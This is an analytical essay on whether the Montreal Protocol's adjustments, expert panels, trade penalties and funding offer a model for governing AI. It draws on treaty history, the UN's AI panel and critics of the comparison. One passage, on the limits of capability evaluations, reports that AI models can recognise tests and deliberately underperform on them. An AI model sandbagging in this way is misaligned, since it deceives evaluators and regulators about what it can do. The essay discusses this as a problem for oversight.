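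The weak point of this plan is that its limits would lapse unless the members agreed to continue them, whereas the ozone limits stay in force unless the parties change them. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to run out. Finke recognises part of the problem, which is that companies expecting a time limit to expire could spend the last years preparing for it, and suggests that agreement among only some of the members might be enough to move on. Limits that stayed until two-thirds voted to relax them would be safer, though governments would probably be more reluctant to accept them.

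### Whether AI would outrun the sequence

One objection is that a framework can stall for decades while AI changes in months. Villalobos and Maas acknowledge this risk and cite the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that governments resort to a framework when they are already deadlocked, so the protocols will be hard to agree on too. Some governments may also do no more than the framework's vague duties require.

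The climate convention shows that starting with a framework and adding a protocol, as the ozone negotiators did, is not enough. Dowdeswell (1995), then head of UNEP, called the precautionary approach of the ozone treaties "a major precedent" for the climate convention. Climate negotiators followed the same sequence, but global emissions kept rising.

Supporters of the ozone model can reply that the climate treaties lacked the ozone treaty's best feature, fast adjustment. This is a good reply as far as tightening goes. The Kyoto Protocol's second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, needed an amendment. Governments adopted it in December 2012, but it took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. An adjustment under the ozone treaty would have been in force by the end of 2013.

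However, an adjustment can only change an existing limit, and governments have yet to agree on a first one for AI. Villalobos and Maas have a more useful proposal for this stage. They would put firm duties into the framework itself wherever states already agree, perhaps including bans on some kinds of AI, and add a list of protocols that members must negotiate by set dates. The Toronto Group's resolution did a similar job for ozone. A deadline makes it harder for governments to postpone negotiations, though it can't make them agree to limits they oppose.

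Adjustments may also be too slow for AI. With six months' notice before the meeting and about eight months after it, a change takes around 14 months. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, developers can do

2^(14/12) ≈ 2.2

times as much with the same compute by the time the new threshold applies. A threshold that was right when someone proposed it would be more than twice too high on its first day.

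Governments could deal with this by scheduling the reductions in advance, as the 1987 protocol did, and using adjustments only to correct the schedule. They could also let a technical body change the threshold within weeks, as MIRI proposes. The parties to the ozone treaty never gave their experts that power, and governments that worry about falling behind in AI may not want to give it to theirs.

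A weak start is also riskier for AI than it was for ozone. The modest cuts of 1987 let more chlorine into the stratosphere than stricter cuts would have, but the damage was gradual and the parties had time to tighten the limits. People who fear losing control of AI think the first serious mistake could be permanent. For them, a modest first limit is useful only if it is strict enough to prevent that mistake. Finke's plan meets this concern by starting with strict limits, but governments would then have to agree at the outset on what a framework convention lets them postpone.

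## The treaty as a model for scientific and technical panels

Governments that can't agree on limits for AI may still be able to agree on facts. The ozone treaty has had a permanent system for supplying facts since before its first cuts, and some people would copy that system first. Harris leaned this way when imagining governments pooling what their experts know. The better-known proposals for an "IPCC for AI" rest on similar reasoning but are modeled on the UN's climate panel. The ozone panels differ from the climate panel in that one of them includes engineers from industry, who judge which substitutes work, and all the ozone panels report to governments that have a duty to review the treaty's limits.

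### From an expert report to a decision

According to UNEP's *Article 6* page, the parties must reassess their control measures at least every four years, starting in 1990, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each review, they must convene expert panels, which have a year to report. The parties don't have to tighten the measures after a review.

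UNEP set up four panels in 1988, and the parties approved them the next year, as UNEP's *Assessment Panels* page recounts. Two of them soon merged, which left three:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel, which draws on hundreds of scientists, reports on the state of the ozone layer and on related climate questions.
- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel reports on the harm that ozone loss does to people and nature.
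- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, or TEAP, reports on substitutes, their costs and the remaining uses of controlled substances.

Solomon described how the reports fitted together in her 2021 interview with the Future of Life Institute. The scientists explained which chemicals had to be eliminated, and TEAP worked out which ones industry could give up. The effects panel estimated, for example, how many skin cancer cases there would be by 2050 if nothing changed. The experts presented all three reports at a UN meeting to officials, who made the decisions.

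She called TEAP "highly, highly influential" in that interview, but on Your Undivided Attention four years later she said that the panels gathered information and that even "advisory" was too strong a word for them. Both descriptions are probably fair. TEAP's rules forbid it to recommend policy, but once it has found that a cheap substitute works, a government has few good reasons to refuse a cut.

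TEAP also reports on technical progress every year, usually in May or June, in time for the negotiators' mid-year meeting. The next full assessments from all three panels are due by 31 December 2026, and the parties will consider them in 2027.

The route from report to decision is easiest to follow in a request for an exemption. Suppose a government wants its farmers to keep using methyl bromide, a fumigant that the treaty has phased out for most purposes. UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* sets out the steps:

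1. The government applies by 24 January. It has to show that losing the fumigant would seriously disrupt a market and that its farmers have no feasible and acceptable alternative.
2. A TEAP committee reviews the application and publishes its first recommendation, normally in May.
3. Governments discuss the recommendation in June or July, and the applicant can supply more information.
4. The committee makes a final recommendation, and the parties vote or agree on it at their annual meeting near the end of the year.

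The whole process takes less than a year. A similar procedure covers chemicals not yet on the treaty's lists. Any government can report one. The scientific panel then estimates how much ozone it could destroy, and TEAP considers how widely companies might use it and what could replace it. The parties can adopt stricter limits on a listed chemical by adjustment.

### Engineers on the technology panel

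TEAP has about 20 members. Its five committees do most of the detailed work, on foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, refrigeration, and medical and chemical uses. Each committee also has about 20 members, so the whole system needs only around 110 people. Governments nominate the panel's members, who serve unpaid and may not take instructions from a government or an employer. About half are supposed to come from developing countries.

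Andersen, an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), set up the first technical panel with Vic Buxton of Canada. In the same 2021 interview, he said that they recruited experts from organisations already committed to protecting the ozone layer, and deliberately did not seek wide participation or a balance of interests. He reasoned that these experts needed a solution for their own employers, whereas others might be content to describe the problem or want to protect the old product. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) credits the head of UNEP, Mostafa Tolba, with endorsing this approach, which also brought in military experts.

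The companies sent engineers rather than their political leaders. Solomon called the engineers "a bunch of guys with slide rules" and thought this choice was why the panel worked so well.

Some members could also act on what they found. The chair of the halon committee led the association that set American standards for where buildings and vehicles needed halon. Whenever his committee found an alternative for some use, he had the association withdraw its approval of halon for that use. Members from the coast guard did much the same with the rules for ships. Engineers who had met on a committee invented a way of soldering electronics that left nothing to clean off, so factories no longer needed the solvent. They patented it and gave it away. Andersen thought their employers, who were competitors, would never have let them work together otherwise.

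Andersen counted 240 separate sectors that used the chemicals, so there was a great deal to find out. Pressure also came from outside the panels. In 1987 an American environmental group used EPA data to name the country's largest emitters of CFCs, including the telephone company AT&T. The following January AT&T announced that a solvent made from orange and lemon peel could clean half of its electronics at least as well as CFC-113. Companies with a deadline and a bad reputation would presumably have found some substitutes without TEAP.

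Andersen is also describing his own achievement, and says he can find almost no valid criticism of any of the panels' findings. The basic mechanism is still convincing, because a company can easily tell a government that no substitute exists, but it is much harder to tell that to a committee that includes a competitor's engineer who already uses one.

The parties have since moved away from Andersen's way of recruiting. UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*, from 2012, requires a balance of expertise and makes members declare their interests every year, including patents and jobs with affected companies. A strong opinion doesn't count as a conflict of interest. Members may withhold commercial secrets, but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.

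How quickly governments acted on good evidence also depended on what they had to do. By the mid-2000s Andersen thought the parties had become complacent, so he assembled a small team of scientists, including one from the chemical company DuPont. In 2007 the team calculated that the ozone treaty had already done more for the climate than the Kyoto Protocol could have done with every country taking part and complying. That same year the parties sped up the phase-out of HCFCs, which meant adjusting an existing timetable. The team's second paper, in 2009, made the case for limiting HFCs. The parties took seven years to agree to those limits, which extended the treaty to a new group of chemicals.

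### What the climate panel does differently

The IPCC also dates from 1988. Its authors assess published research in cycles of five to seven years, and governments approve the summaries line by line. One of its three working groups covers ways to cut emissions, but the IPCC has no standing committees of engineers who answer questions from a treaty's member governments every year. Its reports now mainly inform the Paris Agreement, which has no binding cuts for governments to tighten when the findings get worse.

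Solomon has worked on both ozone and climate assessments. She considers the two science panels similar and has often wished that the climate side had a technology panel like TEAP. Andersen said that he and Solomon had tried for years to persuade the climate convention to create one. He suggested that industries could set up unofficial versions themselves. He had seen something similar in Europe, where companies in a sector that used HFCs could bring the European Union a single plan for their share of the cuts. If they brought conflicting plans, officials would write one for them.

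### The calls for an IPCC for AI

In December 2018, Canada and France announced an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. It began work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, which ran working groups and projects but never became a regular source of assessments for governments. It is now part of the OECD.

The idea returned in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (Kaspersen and Wallach 2023), a set of proposals sent to the UN, included a Global AI Observatory. Geoff Mulgan and five colleagues had modelled the observatory on the IPCC but wanted it to work much faster. It would keep a database of incidents and a register of the most important AI systems, publish an annual report, and possibly reward employees who reported harmful conduct. The following month Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google,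 called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC.

In September 2024, 21 researchers and policy specialists signed the Manhattan Declaration, a call for shared scientific understanding of AI. The signatories included people from Alibaba and IBM, according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”*.

Few people who want an expert body for AI seem to have named the ozone panels as the model. Harris is the clearest case, but was drawn to the sharing of information, which the IPCC also provides. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute's interviewer came close by asking Andersen whether other catastrophic risks needed a panel like TEAP. Andersen agreed, but his answer was about climate.

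Proposals based on the IPCC also tend to limit the role of companies. Kaspersen and Wallach want technical help from industry but would not give it the final say over standards or let developers assess their own systems. They suggest that the big technology firms meet every quarter to exchange views on governance, but participants would not have TEAP's job of judging whether a rival's claims about what is technically possible are true.

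### Two expert bodies in 2026

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the writing. Britain provides the staff, and about 30 governments nominate people to an advisory panel. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates between them. The report covers mainly the risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them, and makes no policy recommendations. Company researchers can comment on drafts.

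The second body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. It has 40 members with three-year terms. They must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and they may add briefs on particular subjects. They may not cover military uses. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

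At least three members of the UN's AI panel have close ties to large AI companies. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* lists researchers from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and another member, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba's cloud business. Like TEAP's members, they serve in a personal capacity.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that China and Russia voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate objected to how the UN had chosen the members, and the Inquirer quotes her as saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". The vote matters even though the panel only publishes reports and takes no authority from governments, because an expert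 body can't supply agreed facts to a government that doesn't accept it as a source.

The panel first met in March, released its preliminary report on 1 July, and presented the findings to governments in Geneva the following week. United Nations (2026) promises a first comprehensive report in 2027.

| Body | People from industry | Reports | What governments must do with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone panels | Engineers on TEAP and its committees | Yearly on technology, full assessments about every four years | Review the treaty's limits |
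| IPCC | Few, mostly as authors or reviewers | Full assessments every five to seven years | Take stock under the Paris Agreement, then choose their own targets |
| International AI Safety Report | Reviewers of drafts | About once a year, with updates | Nothing |
| UN panel on AI | At least three of 40 members | Yearly, with briefs | Discuss them |

Both AI bodies are faster than the ozone panels' four-year cycle, but AI may be too fast even for them. The UN panel's July report cites a finding that the length of software task that leading AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. If it doubles every four months, the length of task grows between one annual report and the next by a factor of

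2^(12/4) = 8,

and over a four-year cycle by a factor of about 4,000. The panel's briefs could help, provided that its members, who have other jobs, can write them quickly enough.

The UN panel's work doesn't feed into a decision, which is a bigger problem than speed. The panel presents its work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments talk but adopt no limits. In the ozone system, the treaty came first and the panels served it. Supporters of an expert body for AI can reply that governments need a common understanding before they can negotiate. Mulgan and colleagues called shared knowledge the "necessary condition" for countries to decide their own priorities. The climate record suggests that shared knowledge, even if necessary, is far from sufficient.

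### Whether AI has anything like an ozone measurement

Any station with the right instrument could measure how much ozone was overhead, but AI has no single quantity like this. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers sexual deepfakes, lost jobs, cyberattacks and AI systems that people can't control, which can't be added up into one total.

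The objection is sound, but it makes the ozone evidence seem clearer than it was. Andersen and colleagues recount that Antarctic stations recorded an ozone loss of about 20% in 1981, but none of the scientists published the results that year or checked them with other stations. British scientists raised the alarm only in 1985, and they blamed CFCs before anyone had proved the cause. According to Andersen, scientists were still advising negotiators to wait in the run-up to the protocol because the hole might have another explanation, but governments signed anyway. Measurements were essential, but somebody had to be responsible for comparing them, and governments had to be willing to act before the experts were certain.

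The most promising substitute for an ozone measurement is the capability evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do, including dangerous tasks such as breaking into computer systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, produces the nearest thing to a single number. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and finds the task length, measured in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For the leading models, that length was about an hour in March 2025, and it has grown rapidly since.

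These evaluations are closer to ozone-depleting potentials than to measurements of the ozone layer. Scientists can estimate a chemical's potential before any factory makes it in bulk, and an evaluation likewise gives some idea of what a model could do before its developer releases it. To find out what harm AI has done, governments would need something like the incident databases that the OECD and MIT keep, which depend on people noticing harm and reporting it.

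Evaluations are also much less stable than chemical potentials. The United Nations report describes several ways in which they go wrong:

- Models may have seen the answers in training. This makes them look more capable than they are, so testers increasingly keep their questions private.
- Tests become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions at doctoral level, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%, which leaves almost no room to tell a very good model from a better one.
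- Models can sometimes recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it, whether on a person's instructions or not.

The last of these has no counterpart in atmospheric chemistry, since CFC-11 reacts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. It also makes a low score much weaker evidence than a high one. A model that carries out a difficult cyberattack on a new test can evidently do so, but if it fails, it may be incapable, the testers may have given it poor tools, or it may have held back. A treaty could therefore reasonably use evaluations to trigger restrictions, but treating a low score as proof of safety would be risky.

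The leading developers have begun to restrict models when evaluations show that they exceed certain risk thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds, and no outside body checks them against a common standard. An expert panel could start by agreeing on the tests, much as the ozone scientists agreed on ozone-depletion potentials, though it would have to replace the tests far more often than the scientists revised the potentials.

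### Evidence that belongs to companies

Unlike the stratosphere, an AI model normally belongs to the company that built it. The UN panel's report says that 91% of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Without the kind of independent testing that medicines and aircraft undergo, the public depends largely on developers' goodwill.

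Chemical companies had private knowledge too, but they had less control over the evidence of harm. After a 1972 meeting that DuPont called, 19 manufacturers formed a panel that eventually paid for at least $20 million of research at universities and government laboratories. Some of those companies later attacked the science, but they couldn't stop anyone from measuring the air. The British scientist James Lovelock had found CFCs almost as far south as Antarctica, using a shipboard instrument he had invented.

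Open-weight models give outside researchers something similar for AI, because anyone can download and test them without asking the developer. However, the best of them are some months behind the leading closed models, so the risks researchers study are often out of date. Governments would need to require access to closed models. Some methods of checking whether a model is being honest rely on its internal workings, which testers can't see if they can only send it questions. The European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which is a start, but this covers harm after release. American law could do the most, since the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. The United States is also one of the two countries that voted against the UN panel.

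Putting company engineers on the panel, as TEAP did, would get around part of the problem. TEAP could not make companies hand over secrets. Its engineers shared what they knew because their employers wanted to stop using CFCs and needed substitutes. AI companies have no comparable wish to stop building frontier models. Under Andersen's original rule, only organisations committed to giving up the product could send experts, so few of the people who understand these models best would qualify.

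A panel with a narrower task might still attract the leading developers. They all need, for example, tests that models can't recognise as tests, and better ways to detect deception and protect models from theft. Their engineers could work on these together without agreeing on whether to slow down. They would also learn which of their competitors' safeguards work, and a regulator could then ask companies that lacked those safeguards why they had not adopted them.

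## The treaty as a model for trade penalties and payments

A government can accept all of an expert panel's findings and still leave the cuts in CFCs to others, because it benefits from the protected ozone layer either way. Economists call this free-riding. On one view, the Montreal Protocol overcame it by making staying out more expensive than joining. Members refused to trade in CFCs with outsiders, gave developing countries extra time and paid their extra costs. A few writers on AI want a treaty with similar penalties and payments.

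### What outsiders stood to lose

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), the economist Scott Barrett considers the trade measures to be the treaty's main incentive. These measures ban trade between members and non-members in controlled substances and in products that contain them. For example, a country outside the treaty could not buy CFCs from members or sell them refrigerators containing CFCs.

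Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990. Under the 1987 text, from 1993 they could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their own consumption, so each tonne exported this way would count against the seller's allowance. The London amendment went further and banned those exports. However, members could exempt a non-member that kept to the treaty's limits and reported its data, so a country could avoid the penalties without joining.

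The treaty also raised the possibility of a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. Experts found that such a ban was not feasible, and the members never adopted it.

A threat to stop trading is often hard to believe because carrying it out would also hurt the country that makes it. The ozone treaty's trade bans were more believable because they also protected members' industries. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that without the bans, manufacturers could have moved to a country outside the treaty and kept selling to members. Barrett writes that the threat was enough and that members never had to carry it out.

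### How a penalty creates a tipping point

A hypothetical example shows how the trade measures could change a government's decision. Suppose that joining the treaty costs a country 3, and that each member it cannot trade with costs it 1. The example leaves out the benefit of the ozone layer, since one country's cuts make little difference to the protection it gets.

| Members already in the treaty | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out | Better choice |
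|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | Stay out |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Stay out |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Either |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | Join |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | Join |

Without the trade penalty, staying out would cost nothing however many countries joined, so every country would free-ride. With the penalty, three members is a tipping point. Each member beyond that makes staying out more expensive for the countries still outside, until everyone joins. The treaty collapses if it has fewer than three members. With two, for example, either could save 3 by leaving and lose only 1 in trade.

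The difficulty is getting enough countries to join at the start. Heal and Kunreuther call a group whose joining brings in everyone else a "tipping set". The ozone negotiators addressed this difficulty by having the treaty take effect only after a minimum number of countries had ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, interpret this kind of rule as a way to get past the tipping point, because no country has to make cuts until the group is large enough.

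Payments make it easier to get a treaty started. If joining costs a country 3 and a fund covers 2 of that, the country gains by joining once the treaty has two members, rather than the four it would need without the fund.

The example is too optimistic in one respect, because members also lose their trade with outsiders. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) give Barrett's formulas, which include this loss. Suppose there are ten countries and *m* of the other nine have joined. The tenth country then compares

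cost of joining = 3 + (9 − *m*)

cost of staying out = *m*

The two are equal when *m* = 6, so the tipping point is twice as high as before. A trade penalty therefore works much better when a treaty's first members already account for most of the world's trade.

There is some evidence that this happened with ozone. Wagner's *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (2016) used the dates on which countries ratified the protocol to estimate how they influenced one another. Barrett and Dannenberg cite it as showing that, because of the trade restrictions, early members caused others to join.

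The 1987 text already contained the trade measures, but China and India stayed out until the parties agreed to pay developing countries' costs. *Lessons from Ozone* concludes that the payments had the largest effect. That may be right for those two countries, though the trade bans were only beginning to apply when the parties created the fund, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### More time and money for developing countries

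Developing countries had ten more years than other countries to phase out CFCs. The gap grew to fourteen years when the Copenhagen meeting moved other countries' deadline from 2000 to 1996, because the ten years still ran from the 2000 deadline set in London. In the meantime, developing countries could increase their consumption, but only to 0.3 kilograms per person, which limited how much of its business the industry could shift to them.

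The Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991, pays what the treaty calls agreed incremental costs. If a refrigerator factory needs a new machine anyway, and one that works without CFCs costs $1.3 million instead of $1 million, the fund would pay the extra $300,000. It also pays for government ozone offices and for training customs officers and repair technicians. Developed countries contribute roughly in proportion to their share of the UN budget. A committee of seven developing and seven developed countries must approve the spending by a majority of each group.

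According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors pledged $5.14 billion between 1991 and 2025. The fund approved $4.49 billion of spending and paid out $3.90 billion, an average of about $110 million a year. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. This is cheap for a change in the refrigerators, foams and solvents used in most of the world.

Money for the fund has lately become harder to raise. The fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million, by far its largest yet, according to a list published by the Multilateral Fund. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the treaty's technology panel estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years. That total is 41% to 57% of the panel's estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat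 describes it as adequate.

Members that miss a target are also offered help before they are punished. According to the Stimson Center, countries report their own failures to a ten-member committee and can ask for more time and assistance. The committee names those that fall behind, and they risk losing trade. That risk gives governments a reason to comply, but they still have to police their own factories, and some violations are missed. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of CFC-11, which investigators from a British campaign group traced to illegal production in China.

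### Schwab's proposals and two related ones

In 2026 Josephine Schwab, who leads a research team on AI governance at the British organisation Arcadia Impact, applied the trade measures to AI more directly than most writers had. Schwab made these proposals in reply to a climate specialist who had read Schwab's article comparing AI and climate governance and saw little in it to act on. The parallels felt to that reader more like evidence of how hard it is to act wisely on a fast-moving problem.

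Schwab agreed that the article mainly diagnosed the problem, and explained that it had to serve both climate and AI readers. For the AI side, Schwab offered three proposals:

- Governments should make specific capability benchmarks legally binding, so that a company could not release a model above a threshold without meeting set conditions. METR's tests of models before release could be the starting point.
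- A treaty should make leaving expensive, through conditions on access to members' markets or through legal liability. The second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, where leaving costs nothing, took effect on 27 January 2026, as Zaelke notes in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*.
- Campaigners should work through existing political channels. Climate groups have spent decades earning trust and access to parliaments, and AI campaigners would lose time if they started from nothing.

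The first two proposals fit together well, because a country that wants to keep unsafe models out of its market needs a legal test to identify them. Schwab admits that developers have been improving their models too fast for anyone to set lasting benchmarks. The third proposal is the easiest to act on, since it requires no treaty. But the reply does not specify which governments would impose the market conditions or what those conditions would cost an outsider, so it answers the reader's complaint better for campaigners than for diplomats.

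*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 textbook chapter by Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, borrows the treaty's payments and technology transfer but doesn't propose a trade penalty. It describes the same free-riding problem in AI, where each country gains if others restrict dangerous capabilities but would like to keep its own. Elsewhere, it explains that drug companies rarely compete by cutting safety tests because regulators would refuse to let them sell the drug. National governments already impose this kind of condition on market access without a treaty.

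The Stimson Center's 2024 study of cyberspace starts from the ozone treaty's payments and trade penalties, which it calls "carrots and sticks". Its advice for cyberspace is mostly carrots. It recommends expert panels, help for countries with weak defences, and a body that would monitor commitments and call out malicious acts by states. Although it praises the ozone treaty's penalties, it sets out no equivalent of the trade bans. This is understandable, because a government can often deny that it was behind a cyberattack, but it could not easily hide its failure to join the ozone treaty.

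### What an AI treaty could withhold or offer

Chips are the closest equivalent to a controlled substance, because most countries have to import them from a few suppliers. But countries outside the treaty would keep the chips they already have, and an embargo would encourage them to join only if joining would end it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, mainly to slow a rival, and China cannot end those restrictions by signing a safety agreement. The restrictions have also given Chinese companies a strong reason to design their own chips.

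Cloud services are easier to withhold, since a provider can close an account in a day. Losing access would hurt countries that rent most of their computing power but have little effect on those with large data centres of their own.

Members could also bar companies in non-member countries from selling AI services in their markets. But a member couldn't tell from a chatbot's answers how much compute its developer used in training, just as importers couldn't tell whether a product had been made with CFCs, the problem that defeated that ban. The member would need records from the developer, or inspections in a country that had refused to join. Open-weight models would be even harder to control, because anyone can copy the files without sending anything through customs.

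*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, 2026) proposes a different kind of penalty. Companies would need tradable permits for frontier compute, and those that invested in safety would pay less. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating more expensive than complying. The proposal follows carbon trading rather than the ozone treaty, and Barrett's criticism of the Kyoto Protocol applies to one obvious way of enforcing it. If members barred a large buyer from the permit market, the price of permits would fall and honest sellers would lose money, so they might prefer not to punish the buyer. The ozone treaty's trade bans were easier to enforce because they mostly helped members' industries.

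Most countries have no frontier AI developers, so they would give up little by joining an AI treaty. In return, they might accept access to the best models, computing power for hospitals and universities, and help setting up an office to track chips. The Multilateral Fund already provides help very similar to the last of these.

Paying the countries that do have frontier developers is much harder, because nobody can calculate the incremental cost of giving up a lead in AI. The ozone fund could calculate incremental costs by comparing the prices of two machines. For AI, the cost might include the loss of a military advantage and of profits in an industry far larger than the CFC industry ever was.

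A grace period has a similar problem. Today's language models rest on a design first published less than ten years before 2026, so a ten-year delay could cover the whole period that matters. A grace period for China would be especially awkward, because American politicians kept challenging its status as a developing country after the quarrel over its Kyoto exemption. Perlo notes that the House of Representatives voted unanimously against that status in 2023. Extra time for countries without frontier developers would be more acceptable, provided that a low limit on their compute stopped companies from moving there.

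### If the largest producer stays out

Members of the ozone treaty never had to use its trade penalties against the largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals, the United States, because it was a founding member. For AI, the obvious test is whether such penalties would work in a treaty without the United States, whose president has already rejected any international scheme.

The earlier example can be extended to this case. Suppose that nine ordinary countries have joined and the tenth, which supplies most of the world's AI chips and services, has not. Trade with an ordinary country is still worth 1, but trade with the large producer is worth 6. If the members stop trading with it, each of them pays

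3 for joining + 6 for lost trade = 9.

A member that left would lose its trade with the other eight members, at a cost of 8, but would still be better off leaving. Each departure would make the next one more attractive, so the penalty would now drive countries out of the treaty. The members could avoid this by continuing to trade with the large producer, but then the producer would face no penalty for staying out.

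Kyoto had a milder version of the same problem. After the United States refused to ratify, Canada and Japan worried that industry would move to countries without emissions limits. According to Barrett, they would ratify only if they got generous credit for the carbon their land absorbed. The credit kept them in the treaty but reduced the emissions cuts they had to make.

If the United States stayed out of an AI treaty, the treaty's members would have some leverage over it. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that make advanced chips, and Taiwan could in principle withhold the chips. But both rely on American military protection, and the United States could retaliate by cutting off cloud services or raising tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg show that a penalty is more likely to fail when its targets can retaliate, and they doubt that a promise not to retaliate would be believed.

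They also ran laboratory games in which players could link trade to a shared goal. When creating the link took a majority vote rather than one player's vote, groups tried it less often but were more likely to cooperate successfully, and the players did better overall. This suggests that a large coalition that agrees on its penalties in advance is more likely to succeed than a few governments that impose them alone.

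The United States sometimes gives in to trade threats. In 2002 it imposed tariffs on imported steel, which the World Trade Organization ruled illegal. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. Barrett uses the case to show that a believable threat can work without being carried out.

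However, the United States lost little by giving up the steel tariffs, and it wanted to stay in the World Trade Organization. It would lose far more by accepting limits on frontier AI. A threat to close the European market might persuade American companies to accept safety tests or audits on the models they sell there, even if their government never joined. The ozone treaty set a useful precedent for this by exempting countries outside it that met its limits. The same threat would be much less likely to persuade the US government to stop those companies from training larger models at home.

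If China were the one to stay out, the members would control more of the supply of advanced chips, but the United States already withholds many of them from China. It could offer to sell China those chips, under inspection, if China joined, though it would then be supplying a rival with the hardware the treaty was meant to limit.

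## The case that the comparison is superficial

Everyone who proposes borrowing from the ozone treaty assumes that its members solved a hard problem and that their methods are therefore worth copying. Some critics think the problem was easy. If they are right, the treaty's trade bans, expert panels and fast adjustments deserve less credit than they usually get, and might do little about a problem as hard as AI.

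### An exchange on the treaty's anniversary

On 16 September 2024, the 37th anniversary of the Montreal Protocol's signing, Tom Dlal praised the treaty on the Effective Altruism Forum as one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A commenter replied that ozone was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because the industry was heavily concentrated, had very few production plants and could switch to other chemicals very easily. The commenter thought people misunderstand the treaty when they take its success as a good sign for much harder problems such as climate change, AI and biosecurity.

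Two replies defended the comparison. They pointed out that protecting the ozone layer had still required a joint decision and international cooperation, and that AI is a concentrated industry too. They argued that temporarily pausing the few companies with frontier models wouldn't be that hard, though it might not be a good idea or make AI safe. They also argued that successes are worth studying even when the parallels are few, because people can underrate what is possible once the political will exists.

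The critic's three reasons weaken the comparison less than they seem to, because frontier AI also has few companies and depends on very few chip factories. Only easy substitution clearly distinguishes the ozone case from AI. Other critics have found more differences, though many were writing about nuclear weapons or climate change rather than ozone.

### CFCs were a small business

The economic objection assumes that governments give up a product only when they can easily afford to. *What does it take to ban a thing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives figures that support it. Eighteen companies made most of the world's CFCs in the early 1980s. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of them, but CFCs accounted for only 3% of its sales. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except frontier AI, so a treaty that stopped its development would threaten their whole business. Google is closer to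 DuPont's position, because it earns most of its money from advertising.

Scher estimated in the talk that the industries differ in size by one and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten). But the figures given, $10 billion for the CFC market and $4 trillion for Nvidia's shares, differ by a factor of 400, or 2.6 orders of magnitude. They also measure different things, since the first is a year's sales and the second is the total value of a company's shares.

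A fairer comparison uses yearly sales for both. In March 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the CFC market at $2.7 billion a year, roughly $7.3 billion in 2025 money. Nvidia's revenue was about $130 billion in the financial year ending in January 2025, the last full one before Scher's talk.

| Nvidia | CFC market | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
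|---|---|---|---|
| Share value, $4 trillion | Scher's figure, $10 billion | 400 | 2.6 |
| Yearly sales, $130 billion | Scher's figure, $10 billion | 13 | 1.1 |
| Yearly sales, $130 billion | 1988 figure, $2.7 billion | 48 | 1.7 |
| Yearly sales, $130 billion | 1988 figure after inflation, $7.3 billion | 18 | 1.3 |

Scher's estimate is therefore about right for yearly sales, even though it doesn't follow from the figures in the talk. Nvidia's sales have since grown a lot, so the gap is now wider.

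The amount of CFCs sold also suggests that $10 billion is too high for the 1987 market, unless the figure allows for inflation. UNFCCC's *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category*, *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* and *CFC-113 Sales by End-Use Category* (all 2002) give sales of about 382,000, 425,000 and 226,000 tonnes that year, or 1.03 million tonnes in total. At that volume, a $2.7 billion market works out to about $2.60 per kilogram, and a $10 billion market to nearly $10. The lower price fits better with the Los Angeles Times report, which described CFCs as so cheap that mechanics routinely let leftover gas escape when they recharged car air conditioners.

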